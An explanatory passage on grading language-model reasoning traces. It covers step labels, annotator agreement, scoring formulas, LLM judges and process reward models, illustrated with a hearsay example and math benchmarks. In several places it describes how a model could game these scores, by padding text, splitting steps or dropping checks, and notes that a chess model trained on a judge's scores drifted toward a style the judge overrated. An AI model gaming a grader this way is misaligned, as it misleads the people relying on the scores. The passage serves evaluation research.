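A true statement can also be unnecessary. In the problem about Leah's chocolates, a model might write, "Leah has 10 fewer chocolates than her sister." The arithmetic is correct and about the right people, but the solution never uses the result. A grader who reads the whole trace should call the step irrelevant, while one who reads a step at a time might reasonably expect the difference to be useful. The step is redundant under Song and colleagues' definition because deleting it doesn't harm the solution's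 logic, which is a separate matter from whether the model would still give the same answer. Under first-error labelling, the step passes as correct. PRM800K labellers could call it positive or neutral, depending on whether it seemed like progress when they reached it.

Planning remarks can be irrelevant or correct. "I'll work out why the party is offering this" is irrelevant under the four questions because it announces an action and asserts nothing about the case. "The answer depends on why the party is offering this" is correct, since it makes a true and useful claim. OpenAI's annotated example begins with two planning remarks, both rated 0, or neutral. The first restates the goal, and OpenAI explains that it is not incorrect but makes no progress. The second proposes factoring both numbers, and would be correct by the rules here because it names a method that works. Zheng and colleagues'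 experts had no reason to mark either remark as an error. Kim and Yang leave openings such as "Okay, let's tackle this question" unlabelled.

A missing step has no text for a grader to label. Suppose a trace contains only S1, S2 and "So the statement is not hearsay." Every sentence is true, but the trace never mentions the purpose of the evidence. Under the four questions, the conclusion counts as erroneous because it does not follow from the earlier steps. This label records that something is wrong, but puts the error in the wrong place. The fault is that S5 is missing, while the tokens counted as erroneous are those of a true conclusion.

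The main schemes also record an omission as a fault in the text that remains. Zheng and colleagues treat missing conditions and justifications as errors of completeness, and Song and colleagues have a category for missing premises. Lee and Hockenmaier say that leaving out a step makes the next one incoherent, though that next step may still be valid if a reader could work it out from the query and the earlier steps. PRM800K's requirement that a step be easy to verify can also catch a large gap. To record omissions properly, a grader needs to note, for the trace as a whole, what is missing and where it belongs. Someone must still decide which gaps matter. Models often leave out trivial inferences, and Lee and Hockenmaier find no consensus on how much a trace may omit.

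### How far people agree

People agree much more often on whether a trace contains an error than on where the error is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, annotators labelled the same 18 traces. Pairs agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error, but 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first one. Allowing a difference of one step raised the second figure to 64.3%, so much of the disagreement was about neighbouring steps.

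Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, who also had a reference solution. All three agreed immediately on 95.9% of the school arithmetic solutions that were finally judged correct, and on 66.7% of those finally judged to contain an error. For olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. Agreement was lower on solutions with errors partly because the experts also had to agree on where the error was. All these figures overstate agreement because they exclude discarded solutions. When the first three experts disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more, and they discarded the solution if no three of the five gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of all solutions.

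Agreement is also modest outside mathematics. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for whether evidence supported a factual step and 0.46 for whether a logical step was correct. On this measure, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 18% of the answers, at least one step did not get the same label from three annotators.

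*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, reports agreement of over 95% on the position of errors and over 85% on their type. These figures come from 200 traces on which two language models had already agreed about every step, so they are weak evidence of agreement on difficult traces. Before the main phase of PRM800K, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test. The test set a minimum level of agreement with the researchers but did not measure how often the labellers agreed with one another.

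People also disagree when they label a step's role. Three researchers who applied Kim and Yang's eight labels to 400 sentences reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.672 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In *MR-Align* (2025), two doctoral students chose one or two of 15 labels for each step. Their kappa was 0.508 when the choices had to match exactly and 0.832 when one student's labels only had to include the other's. They seldom contradicted each other outright, but one often added a label that the other had left out.

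None of these studies measured agreement on "correct", "erroneous" and "irrelevant" as defined here. Indirect evidence suggests that people disagree most about "irrelevant". People tested on Song and colleagues' benchmark scored lowest on spotting redundant steps (80.2 out of 100, against 83.8 overall). The difference is small, and the scores measure how well people found faults that GPT-4o had inserted, not how well they agreed with each other.

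A comparison between models shows the same pattern more strongly. *PRO-Step* used a frontier model to check the labels from its own labelling model. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the models had to decide whether the text added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample, so the lowest figure is uncertain, but *PRO-Step* also attributes it to the subjectivity of the question.

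Researchers who annotate by hand have the same difficulty with obvious statements. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "A part of something is present in that something", a line from a collection of science explanations. One research team annotated it as necessary to the reasoning and another as unnecessary, though both could agree that it was true.

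## Turning labels into scores

Once each step has a label, a grader can combine the labels into a score for the whole trace. Different formulas can give the same trace very different scores, and a model can raise most of these scores without reasoning any better.

### Shares of tokens and steps

The simplest scores are shares:

- token share of a label = tokens in steps with that label ÷ all tokens in the trace
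- step share of a label = steps with that label ÷ all steps in the trace

With the token counts assumed earlier (20, 18, 30, 22, 26 and 14), the hearsay trace has these shares:

| Label | Steps | Tokens | Token share | Step share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | S1, S2, S5, S6 | 78 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Irrelevant | S3 | 30 | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| Erroneous | S4 | 22 | 16.9% | 16.7% |

S3 is the longest step, so the irrelevant share is larger by tokens than by steps. Token shares are better for measuring the burden of padding, since providers usually charge by the token and a reader has to read it all. Step shares are closer to a count of mistakes, although they depend on how the grader divides the trace into steps. Neither share measures how important an error is, so an error that decides the case counts no more than a trivial slip of the same length.

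A high correct share means that most of the text is sound and relevant, but a model could get one by padding. Adding 70 tokens of accurate text defining hearsay would raise the correct token share to 74.0% and lower the erroneous share to 11.0%, with S4 still in place. Irrelevant text also lowers the erroneous share. Adding 90 tokens of road-safety advice instead would bring it down to 10.0%. The model could raise the correct step share by putting the two conditions in S1 into separate sentences, which would make five of the seven steps correct, or 71.4%.

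A grader can stop irrelevant text from diluting the errors by leaving it out of the calculation:

- correctness among relevant text = correct ÷ (correct + erroneous)

For the hearsay trace, this score is 78% by tokens (78 of 100) and 80% by steps (4 of 5). Adding road-safety advice would not change it, but the longer definition would still raise it. A model could score 100% by writing "Dan spoke out of court" and then answering, because the formula doesn't count missing steps. To penalize omissions, a grader also needs to measure recall, the share of the necessary points that the trace contains, and someone has to list those points first.

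### Scoring up to the first error

A grader who looks only for the first error can score a trace by how far it gets:

- score up to the first error = tokens before the first erroneous step ÷ all tokens in the trace

In the hearsay trace, 68 of the 130 tokens come before S4, so the score is 52.3% (or 50% by steps). This method suits a proof, where everything that depends on an uncorrected error is in doubt. It works less well for the hearsay trace because it gives no credit for the correction in S5.

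Padding also raises the score if it comes before the error. Without S3, the advice about brakes, only 38 of 100 tokens would precede the error, so including it adds 14 points. A strict PRM800K labeller would treat S3 itself as the first bad step, which would lower the score to 29.2%.

### Taking the minimum or the product

A process reward model often gives each step a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label. The score for the trace can then be the lowest of these numbers or all of them multiplied together. Suppose the model gives S4 a score of 0.2 and every other step 0.9:

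- minimum = 0.2
- product = 0.9⁵ × 0.2 = 0.12

Either way, one bad step gives the whole trace a low score, which makes sense if the conclusion depends on every step. But S6 doesn't depend on S4, and neither formula gives credit for the correction. A single mistake by the grader can also give a sound trace a low score.

If each step's score is the probability that the step is correct, and errors are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. Errors are seldom independent, since one mistake often leads to another. The product also falls as a trace gets longer. A trace of 150 steps that each score 0.99 has a product of 0.22, slightly below the 0.24 of a six-step trace with five steps at 0.99 and one at 0.25. A model could therefore raise the product by writing fewer, larger steps. It could raise the minimum score by leaving out any step that looks doubtful,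 even if the argument needs it.

### The effect of merging two steps

Merging S4 and S5 changes these scores by an amount that depends on the label for the merged step:

| Score, by tokens | S4 and S5 separate | Merged and labelled correct | Merged and labelled erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 60.0% | 76.9% | 40.0% |
| Erroneous share | 16.9% | 0% | 36.9% |
| Correctness among relevant text | 78% | 100% | 52% |
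| Text before the first error | 52.3% | 100% | 52.3% |

The irrelevant share stays at 23.1% throughout because S3 is still a separate step. Anyone comparing two models' shares should therefore check that the grader used the same rules to cut both models' reasoning into steps, and that the resulting steps are similar in size.

### The shortest path to the answer

Another approach is to work out which steps the answer needs and treat the rest as surplus. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, do this with a graph, in five stages:

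1. A program cuts the trace at line breaks or blank lines, whichever are more common. GPT-5 then merges or splits the pieces by number, without rewriting the text.
2. GPT-5 labels what each step does, such as drawing an inference, checking a result or repeating something.
3. GPT-5 finds every step that states an answer, and the system checks whether that answer is right.
4. A program draws an arrow from each step to the next, leaving out steps labelled irrelevant or redundant. It also adds shortcuts. If a step corrects an earlier one, a shortcut skips the error. If a step only confirms an earlier result, a shortcut skips the check. If the model tries a different approach, a shortcut skips the old one.
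5. The program lists the routes from the start to a correct answer, shortest first. GPT-5 reads the steps on each route and decides whether the answer follows rigorously from them alone. The first route to pass is the Shortest Effective Path.

The redundancy ratio, R, is the share of steps that are not on this path:

- R = (steps in the trace − steps on the path) ÷ steps in the trace

In the hearsay trace, S3 would have no arrows, and a shortcut would run from S2 to S5 because S5 corrects S4. The shortest path would then be S1, S2, S5 and S6. It skips two of the six steps, S3 and S4, so R is 33.3%, although those two steps contain 40.0% of the tokens.

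Li and colleagues applied the method to 21 models on 896 questions in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. These are five of the models, with averages per trace:

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Steps | Steps on the path | R | Steps labelled irrelevant or redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 70.3% | 4,160 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4% | 1,080 | 21.5 | 9.1 | 33.6% | 3.3% |
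| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5% | 451 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 36.8% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% | 4,313 | 149.8 | 12.4 | 78.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.3% | 6,955 | 181.2 | 46.8 | 86.5% | 10.5% |

The last two columns show that the amount of surplus text depends heavily on how it is defined. GPT-5 labelled about a tenth of Qwen3-Max's steps irrelevant or redundant, but almost nine-tenths were off the path. The difference comes from steps such as repetitions, abandoned attempts and checks that confirmed a result. Under the definitions used here, most of the repetitions would be irrelevant and many of the abandoned attempts erroneous, but R groups them all together.

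Li and colleagues say that Qwen3-Max uses more than 80% of its inference budget on non-essential steps. R doesn't show this, because it counts steps, which can vary in size, while the budget is measured in tokens. Gemini-3-Pro averages about 390 tokens per step and DeepSeek-R1 about 29. Either Gemini's steps are much larger, in which case R doesn't count any padding inside them, or its token count includes reasoning that is missing from the visible trace. In both cases, the two models' R values are hard to compare.

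The path shows what a reader needs once the answer is known. That answer wasn't available while the model was reasoning, and a check that confirmed the result might have caught a mistake. A model could lower its R by never checking its work. The path can also include steps that the answer doesn't need. If a model works out that Leah has 10 fewer chocolates than her sister and never uses the result, no shortcut skips that step unless GPT-5 labels it irrelevant or redundant. A trace that never reaches a correct answer has no path, so R can't help explain wrong answers.

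### Tracing back from the solution

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use a graph of claims and check them with a program. Their detailed analysis covers Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents beside trees on a grid. GPT-5.2 and a pattern-matching program extract the claims from a trace, and another program compares them with the rules, the clues and the solution. The checking program skips claims about the half-finished grid, which make up less than 15% of the total on average. GPT-5-mini then identifies the earlier claims from which each claim follows. This stage is the least reliable. When the researchers checked 200 of these inferences by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the others lacked a premise.

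The program finds the text that supports the solution by starting from the claims that state the solution and following the arrows backwards. The solution-supporting share is the number of claims it reaches, including those that state the solution, divided by the total number of claims in the trace. In the hearsay trace, the arrows into S6 come from S1, S2 and S5, so the share is four out of six, or 66.7%.

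Their efficiency measure, η, describes how concentrated the reasoning is. Imagine one unit of flow divided equally among the claims that have no premises. At each claim, the flow divides equally among the outgoing arrows, and it leaves the graph at claims that lead nowhere. If p is a claim's share of all the flow that passes through the graph's claims, then:

- H = −Σ p log p
- η = (log V − H) ÷ (log V − log C)

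H is the entropy, which is highest when every claim has the same flow. V is the number of claims in the trace, and C is the smallest number of claims that can state the solution. η is 0 when the flow is spread evenly over the whole graph, and 1 when it is as concentrated as an even spread over C claims.

For the hearsay trace, with S6 as the solution, V is 6 and C is 1. S1 to S5 each start with a fifth of the flow, and S6 receives three-fifths, which gives an η of 0.07. Deleting S3 and S4 raises η only to 0.10, even though the four remaining steps are a complete argument. A straight chain, in which each claim follows from the one before, has an η of 0 because the whole flow passes through every claim. Berdoz and colleagues' formula gives a single path the highest possible entropy, although they describe low entropy as concentration on a single path. A model could raise its η without improving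 the argument by starting from many separate premises that meet at one claim.

The solution-supporting share is easier to interpret. Across 85 solved puzzles, it correlated at 0.58 with claim accuracy, the proportion of checked claims that were true. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that exploration away from the solution is a major source of errors. However, some of the correlation is built into the measure, since a false claim will rarely support a correct solution. Puzzle size may explain more of it, because larger puzzles produce longer traces, with more opportunities to explore away from the solution and to make mistakes.

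### Asking judges for a percentage

A grader can also ask a judge to estimate a share directly, without grading individual steps. *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) did this to test a training method. In this method, an editing model deletes repetitive, illegible and irrelevant text from correct traces, along with anything after the solution. The main model then learns to prefer the edited versions.

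The test of whether the trained model wrote cleaner traces used three judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given each problem and trace, the judges had to estimate what percentage of the text was illegible or irrelevant to the task and return only a number from 0 to 100. The estimate had to cover garbled text, digressions, nonsensical use of symbols and steps that nobody could interpret, and ignore whether the answer was right. The average estimate was lower with CLORE than without it for every training method compared.

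Averaging three judges' estimates reduces the influence of any one judge, but a percentage alone is hard to check. For the hearsay trace, the correct percentage is 23. A judge that overlooked S3 and mistook S5 for a digression would return 20, which is close to correct despite both errors. The percentage also combines illegible and irrelevant text, which are different faults. Wu and colleagues do not report comparing the judges' estimates with people's.

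The editing model's work is easier to check. It is instructed only to delete text, so a program can count what it removed and a reader can see whether the cuts were sensible. In three printed examples, it removed 26%, 62% and 49% of the characters without changing the final answer. In the 62% example, a logarithm problem, the solving model had already found the right answer, 6, when it ran a program to check it. The program returned "False" because of a rounding error, and the solving model spent much of the remaining text trying to find out why. Wu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the percentages don't show how much of a typical trace is removable.

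### Predicting wrong answers

If these scores measure something important about reasoning, they should help predict which answers are wrong. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) introduces R2PE, a benchmark for testing whether reasoning can be used to predict wrong answers. It contains about 38,300 questions and claims from eight data sets, each with five responses from one of several models that are now old. The most common of the five answers counts as the final answer, and about 47% of these are wrong.

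Counting how many of the five answers agree fails to predict errors when a model is consistently wrong. Asked for the nationality of an actor in *Hostage for a Day*, a model answered "American" four times and "Canadian" once, and the right answer was Canadian. The traces gave conflicting information about who the actor was, a sign of a possible error that was missing from the answers.

Xu and colleagues use a small language model to look for such conflicts. It compares two responses at a time and estimates how far each sentence in one supports or contradicts each sentence in the other. For each sentence in the second response, a program finds the sentence in the first that supports it best and records the score. It keeps the lowest of these scores for each pair of responses, averages them over all the pairs, and combines the average with the level of agreement between the answers.

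The combined score predicted wrong answers better than agreement alone in all 45 subsets of the benchmark, by an average of 5.1 points on F1. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The F1 scores ranged from 52 to 88, depending on the model and data set. Flagging every answer would score about 64 on the benchmark as a whole.

Taking the minimum seems to have helped. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with an average on two sets of factual questions, F1 fell in all ten comparisons, by up to 8 points. A single contradiction can have little effect on an average over many sentences.

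The method also produced many false alarms. On one set of GPT-4 responses, it caught 68 wrong answers that the agreement check had missed, but it also flagged 53 right answers that the check had accepted. In 14 of the 53, the traces did conflict even though the answer was right. In another 18, the small model had misjudged the text, and the rest involved extra information or different ways of reaching the same answer.

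This is only indirect evidence about step labels. The method detects disagreement between traces, so it would miss an error that all five shared. A grader with some knowledge of the subject might notice that error.

The Tents study comes closer because its program checks the claims themselves. Berdoz and colleagues compared 10 traces that failed with 35 that succeeded on grids of the same sizes:

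| Average per trace | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | 90% | 78% |
| Solution-supporting share | 43% | 33% |
| Position of the first error (0 is the start) | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| η | 0.127 | 0.055 |
| Number of claims | 168 | 256 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, and the first error came about half as far into the graph in failed traces as in solved ones. But ten failures on one kind of puzzle are too few to set a reliable threshold. On average, most claims in failed traces were true and solved traces contained many false ones, so a grader who knew only that 85% of a trace's claims were true would have little idea whether the puzzle was solved.

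Even a strong correlation would not show that bad steps cause wrong answers, because a hard question can produce both. Matching the grids by size only partly controls for difficulty. Among solved puzzles of the same size, longer traces still had lower claim accuracy, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.77, and Berdoz and colleagues take trace length as a sign of difficulty. Traces in R2PE may likewise conflict because the model can't answer the question reliably.

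The answer can also influence the reasoning steps. Suppose a model settles on "hearsay" as soon as it reads that Dan spoke out of court, and then writes S4 to justify that answer. The trace would contain an error and end in a wrong answer, but correcting S4 might not change the answer.

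## How a language model grades steps

A grader needs labels before calculating any of these scores, and people label slowly. Researchers therefore often hand the work to an LLM judge, which is either a general-purpose model following written instructions or a model trained to grade. With a general-purpose model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Collect the inputs: the question, any source material, the trace cut into numbered steps, and a reference solution if one exists.
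2. Write instructions that define each label, cover the hard cases and fix the format of the reply.
3. Send everything to the judge, either in one call or one step at a time.
4. Parse the reply with a program, which checks that every step has exactly one permitted label and that any quoted words really appear in the inputs. If the reply fails, ask again.
5. Repeat the grading, with the same judge or with others.
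6. Take the majority label for each step, and send any step without a majority to a person.

### A prompt for the hearsay trace

A short prompt for Dan's case could read:

> You will get a question, the text of Rule 801(c) and a trace in numbered steps. For each step, ask in order: (1) Does it assert anything? (2) Does it bear on the question? (3) Is it true to the question and the rule? (4) Does it follow from earlier steps? A bare statement of a rule or fact passes (4). Stop at the first "no". Label the step "irrelevant" if the "no" is to (1) or (2), "erroneous" if it is to (3) or (4), and "correct" if there is none. Grade a supposition together with its consequence. Ignore style. For an erroneous step, quote the words in the inputs that conflict with it, or name the inference that fails. Finally, list any steps the argument needs but the trace lacks. Reply in JSON.

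JSON is a standard format for structured data that a program can read. The entry for S4 might be:

```json
{
  "step": 4,
  "evidence": "a party to a lawsuit must prove that Dan survived",
  "explanation": "Misstates why the party offers the statement.",
  "failed_question": 3,
  "label": "erroneous",
  "corrected_by": 5
}
```

The label comes after the explanation because a model writes in order. If the label came first, the explanation could only defend it.

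The request for evidence is meant to discourage vague criticism. *LexReward* (2026), a system for scoring legal reasoning, similarly tells its judge to report only defects it can clearly locate. It also tells the judge to call a step missing only if the current conclusion needs it, which stops the judge from requiring every heading of a standard legal template.

A list of expected steps makes omissions easier to record. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, the judge scores each of four expected steps 0 or 1 for whether it occurs and 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it is. A missing step gets its own 0, so the judge doesn't have to mark the omission as a fault in another step.

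### The whole trace or one step at a time

A judge that grades one step per call has to reread the earlier steps each time. For the hearsay trace, six calls would cover 462 tokens of reasoning in total, compared with 130 in a single call. For a trace of 150 steps with 30 tokens each, 150 calls would cover about 340,000 tokens, compared with 4,500 in a single call.

The single call also lets the judge look ahead. It can see that S5 corrects S4, or that a solution never uses one of its intermediate results. In a long trace, however, the judge has many steps to keep track of and may skip or merge some.

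Xiong and colleagues' judge, StepWiser, grades one chunk at a time. Its prompt contains the problem, the earlier chunks, the new chunk and an instruction to check the new chunk for explicit errors. The only verdicts are positive and negative, so a harmless digression such as S3 should pass.

This design also hides the final answer until the last chunk. A judge that recognizes a wrong answer may search for an error and flag a sound step, while one that recognizes a correct answer may accept a bad step. But the answer also helps the judge decide which steps were relevant. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of hiding the answer. A grader can test it by labeling a sample of traces with the answer hidden and again with it shown, then counting the labels that change.

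### Giving the judge a reference solution

In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026), a judge compares a trace with a reference solution and labels every step in a single pass. For each step, the judge writes an explanation and lists the relevant sentences of the question, related steps elsewhere in the trace, the matching reference steps and any types of error. It then labels the step +1 or −1.

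The trace and the reference solution can have different numbers of steps. A step in the trace may combine several reference steps or cover only part of one. A step can also be correct without matching anything in the reference, so the instructions let the judge assess it from the question or from other steps. About 20% of the human-labelled steps needed more than one match.

Rizvi and colleagues compared this method with rollouts, in which a model completes the trace several times from a given point and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer. They used Llama-3-8B, a small, old model, and compared the labels with human labels on 30 school arithmetic problems and 56 competition problems.

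| | SPARE | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, school arithmetic | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Label accuracy, competition problems | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Average tokens, competition problems | 4,591 | 10,569 |

SPARE was as accurate while using less than half the tokens. The comparison doesn't show how much the reference helped, because measuring that would require running the same judge without one. Rizvi and colleagues also used clean references from existing data sets and left noisy ones for later work.

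In law, the obvious reference is the court's reasoning, which the judge model in the human rights study receives. It helps the model identify what a response left out. But lawyers can reach the same result through different reasoning, and a model that follows the reference too closely will mark an alternative to the court's reasoning as wrong.

### Giving the judge outside facts

A judge sometimes needs outside information to determine whether a step is true. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their judges a summary from Stockfish, a powerful chess program, because a general-purpose model can't reliably tell a strong chess move from a weak one. The summary listed the five best moves, compared the move under discussion with the best one, and mentioned any forced checkmate. The judges then scored whole traces from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness,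 clarity and fluency.

One person scored 50 of the traces on the same scales, and the rankings were close to those of one judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The correlation was highest for relevance (0.89), where the summary should help most, and lowest for completeness (0.69). Kim and colleagues do not report scores from a judge without the summary, so how much the summary helps is unknown.

They also checked claims without a judge. They trained models to write in a fixed format, with sentences such as "Black's win rate is about 87.03%", so that a program could extract each claim and compare it with Stockfish's figure. Training on answers alone raised the rate at which one 8-billion-parameter model found the best move from 21.5% to 54.1%. But the checks showed that the share of positions in which it chose the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. When the training also rewarded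 accurate claims, the model found the best move 54.5% of the time and followed its own analysis 98.5% of the time.

A legal grader can copy part of this approach by giving the judge model the text of the rule and the case record, and by checking quotations with a program. No equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish exists for the harder questions, such as why a party is offering a statement.

### Should the judge reason first?

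In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen3 models pick the better of two responses, with their reasoning mode on and with it off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little with questions of safety or knowledge, and sometimes made the judge worse, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. On three sets of training and test data, one of the models used 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many tokens when it reasoned.

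StepWiser provides direct evidence on labelling steps in mathematics, which is a different task from choosing between two responses. Xiong and colleagues trained one judge to write an analysis before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.5 with the analysis and 47.9 without it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 with it and 34.3 without it. An analysis seems to help only if the judge is good enough to write a useful one.

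A language model should probably reason about some steps and not others. It might need to reason to decide whether S6 follows from S1, S2 and S5, but not to decide that brake maintenance has nothing to do with hearsay. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to choose whether to reason about each item. On data like its training data, this was at least as accurate as reasoning about every item and used about half as much compute.

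### Repeated runs and several judges

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes. With eight verdicts per step, StepWiser's best ProcessBench score rose from 61.9 to 64.1, a small gain that took eight times the work. Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting helps less when there are only two possible verdicts. Another likely reason for the small gain is that voting can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

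Judges from different developers may make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three gave higher overall scores to the models trained on accurate claims than to those trained only on answers. But for the same set of traces, the average fluency score was 3.66 from GPT-4o, 3.38 from Gemini and 2.27 from Claude. A researcher who changes judges partway through a study may therefore mistake a stricter judge's lower scores for a sign of worse reasoning.

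Kim and colleagues also report that Gemini was less consistent about relevance. It gave high scores when a trace found a checkmate, apparently counting that as enough justification. Averaging three judges' scores would hide this, which is a reason to keep the individual scores too.

### Process reward models

The simplest kind of process reward model is a classifier, which reads the trace up to the end of a step and returns a score or a plus or minus sign, with no explanation. It takes little compute to run, but someone has to produce the training labels first.

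Human labels such as PRM800K's are expensive and require expertise. Math-Shepherd (2023) instead labeled steps using rollouts, in which a model continues the solution from the end of a step. If the model can still reach the right answer, the step gets a good label. This method needs only questions with known answers, but it takes a lot of computation.

*LegalReasoner* (2025) adapts the idea to court judgments. Its training labels combine three criteria: whether a step fits the facts and legal logic, whether it makes progress, and whether sampled continuations reach the correct judgment. It flags a step as erroneous if the final score falls below a threshold, so it could flag a true step because the step makes no progress.

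### How StepWiser labels a chunk

Xiong and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, after excluding problems that it always or never solved. From the end of each chunk, the model then wrote 16 completions. The success rate, Q, is the share of these that reach the right answer. They tried three rules for turning Q into a label:

- Absolute: the chunk is good if Q is above 0, meaning that at least one completion succeeds.
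- Ratio: the chunk is good if Q after the chunk ÷ Q before the chunk is above a threshold.
- Effective reward: the chunk is good if Q + α × (change in the chance that at least one of four completions succeeds) is above 0, where α is a constant.

The absolute rule doesn't measure progress. Xiong and colleagues point out that it gives the same label to a chunk that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. But with the settings they chose, the other two rules also label both chunks good. The threshold for the ratio was 0.7 for the larger model, so a chunk could lower the success rate by almost 30% of its earlier value and still pass.

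The absolute rule would be nearly useless for a question with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is hearsay. Even a model that guessed at random would almost always be right at least once in 16 attempts.

### Why a false step can get a good label

A rollout label measures whether a step helped the model that wrote the trace, which is different from whether the step is true. Suppose that model completes the hearsay trace 16 times from each point, with these invented results:

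| Starting point | Right answers out of 16 | Ratio to previous row | Rollout label (threshold 0.7) | Label from the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 8 | | | |
| After S1 | 10 | 1.25 | Good | Correct |
| After S2 | 6 | 0.60 | Bad | Correct |
| After S3 | 6 | 1.00 | Good | Irrelevant |
| After S4 | 9 | 1.50 | Good | Erroneous |
| After S5 | 15 | 1.67 | Good | Correct |
| After S6 | 16 | 1.07 | Good | Correct |

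S2 is true, but it gets a bad label because this model tends to conclude "hearsay" from "out of court". S4 is false, but it gets a good label because it brings up the question of purpose, and the model then often corrects the mistake. S3 doesn't change the success rate, so it passes. A model without this tendency might have the same success rate before and after S2, in which case S2 would get a good label.

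With only 16 completions, a fall from 10 to 6 could also easily happen by chance, without any change in the true success rate. Xiong and colleagues argue that their labels are likely to be reliable because they come from unbiased estimates, but those estimates measure only the success rate.

Rizvi and colleagues compared rollout and SPARE labels with people's. Among steps that matched a single reference step, rollouts gave bad labels to about 33% of the steps that people considered correct, and good labels to about 15% of those they considered wrong. SPARE had the opposite weakness, giving bad labels to 16% of the correct steps and good labels to 30% of the wrong ones. Combining the two might therefore work better than using either alone, as Rizvi and colleagues suggest.

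### Training the judge and testing it

StepWiser is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat outputs that earn rewards. For each chunk, the judge writes four analyses, each ending in a verdict. A verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the rollout label and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the analysis, so a correct verdict reached through bad reasoning still earns 1. This is worrying because rewarding only the answer made models' reasoning worse in Kim and colleagues' chess experiments.

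The training data also needs a balance of good and bad chunks. Under the absolute rule, 70.2% of the smaller model's chunks were good, so a judge could do well by approving nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues discarded enough of the larger group to make the two equal. Without this balancing, the larger judge's score under the ratio rule fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because it approved too many bad steps.

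They tested the judges on ProcessBench, whose labels come from people. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on traces with errors and on traces without them, so a judge that approves everything scores 0. These graders have about 7 billion parameters each:

| Grader | Training signal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts, absolute rule | 31.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues' classifier | Rollouts, effective reward | 39.7 |
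| RL-TANGO, which also learns by reinforcement | Final answers only | 43.9 |
| StepWiser | Rollouts, absolute rule | 53.8 |
| StepWiser | Rollouts, ratio rule | 60.5 |
| StepWiser | Rollouts, effective reward | 61.9 |

A judge can therefore learn a good deal about errors from labels based on usefulness, at least in mathematics. StepWiser averages 58.4 on the three harder parts of ProcessBench. A grader of similar size trained on PRM800K's human labels averages 52.5, according to scores that Rizvi and colleagues list. The two started from different models, so the labels may not explain the gap.

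The classifiers that Rizvi and colleagues trained on SPARE's labels were much weaker at finding errors. On competition problems, the better of the two located the first error in only 16.0% of faulty traces, although it accepted 89.2% of sound ones. The grader trained on human labels scored 48.0% and 90.1%. A grader trained on labels that agree with people about three-quarters of the time can still miss most errors.

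Rollout labels are better suited to guiding a model as it writes. Xiong and colleagues had StepWiser check each chunk and had the solving model rewrite rejected chunks up to five times. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.4% to 63.3%, compared with 61.5% when the best classifier did the checking. Rejecting a true chunk matters little here, because the aim is to reach the right answer.

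Rewarding a model for high scores from a general-purpose judge is riskier. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's scores as part of the reward, their chess model began to write in an informal, thinking-out-loud style. They suspect that the judge scored self-questioning as if it were careful reasoning. Two other judges gave that model's traces overall scores of 2.25 and 2.65, and gave 3.42 and 3.50 to traces from the model trained with Stockfish's checks.

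## How reliable the judges are

Researchers test a judge in three main ways. They compare its labels with people's labels for the same steps, plant errors in sound reasoning and count how many the judge finds, or have the judge grade the same text more than once to see whether its labels change. Human labels are slow to collect, and people often disagree about where an error is. Planted errors have known positions, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes models really make. Repeated grading needs no human labels, but it measures only how consistent the judge is.

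### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose people and a judge both label 1,000 steps, and the people's labels are right. To keep the sums simple, count correct and irrelevant steps together as "sound". Three measures describe how well the judge finds errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of erroneous steps that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of sound steps that the judge passes.
- Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are erroneous.

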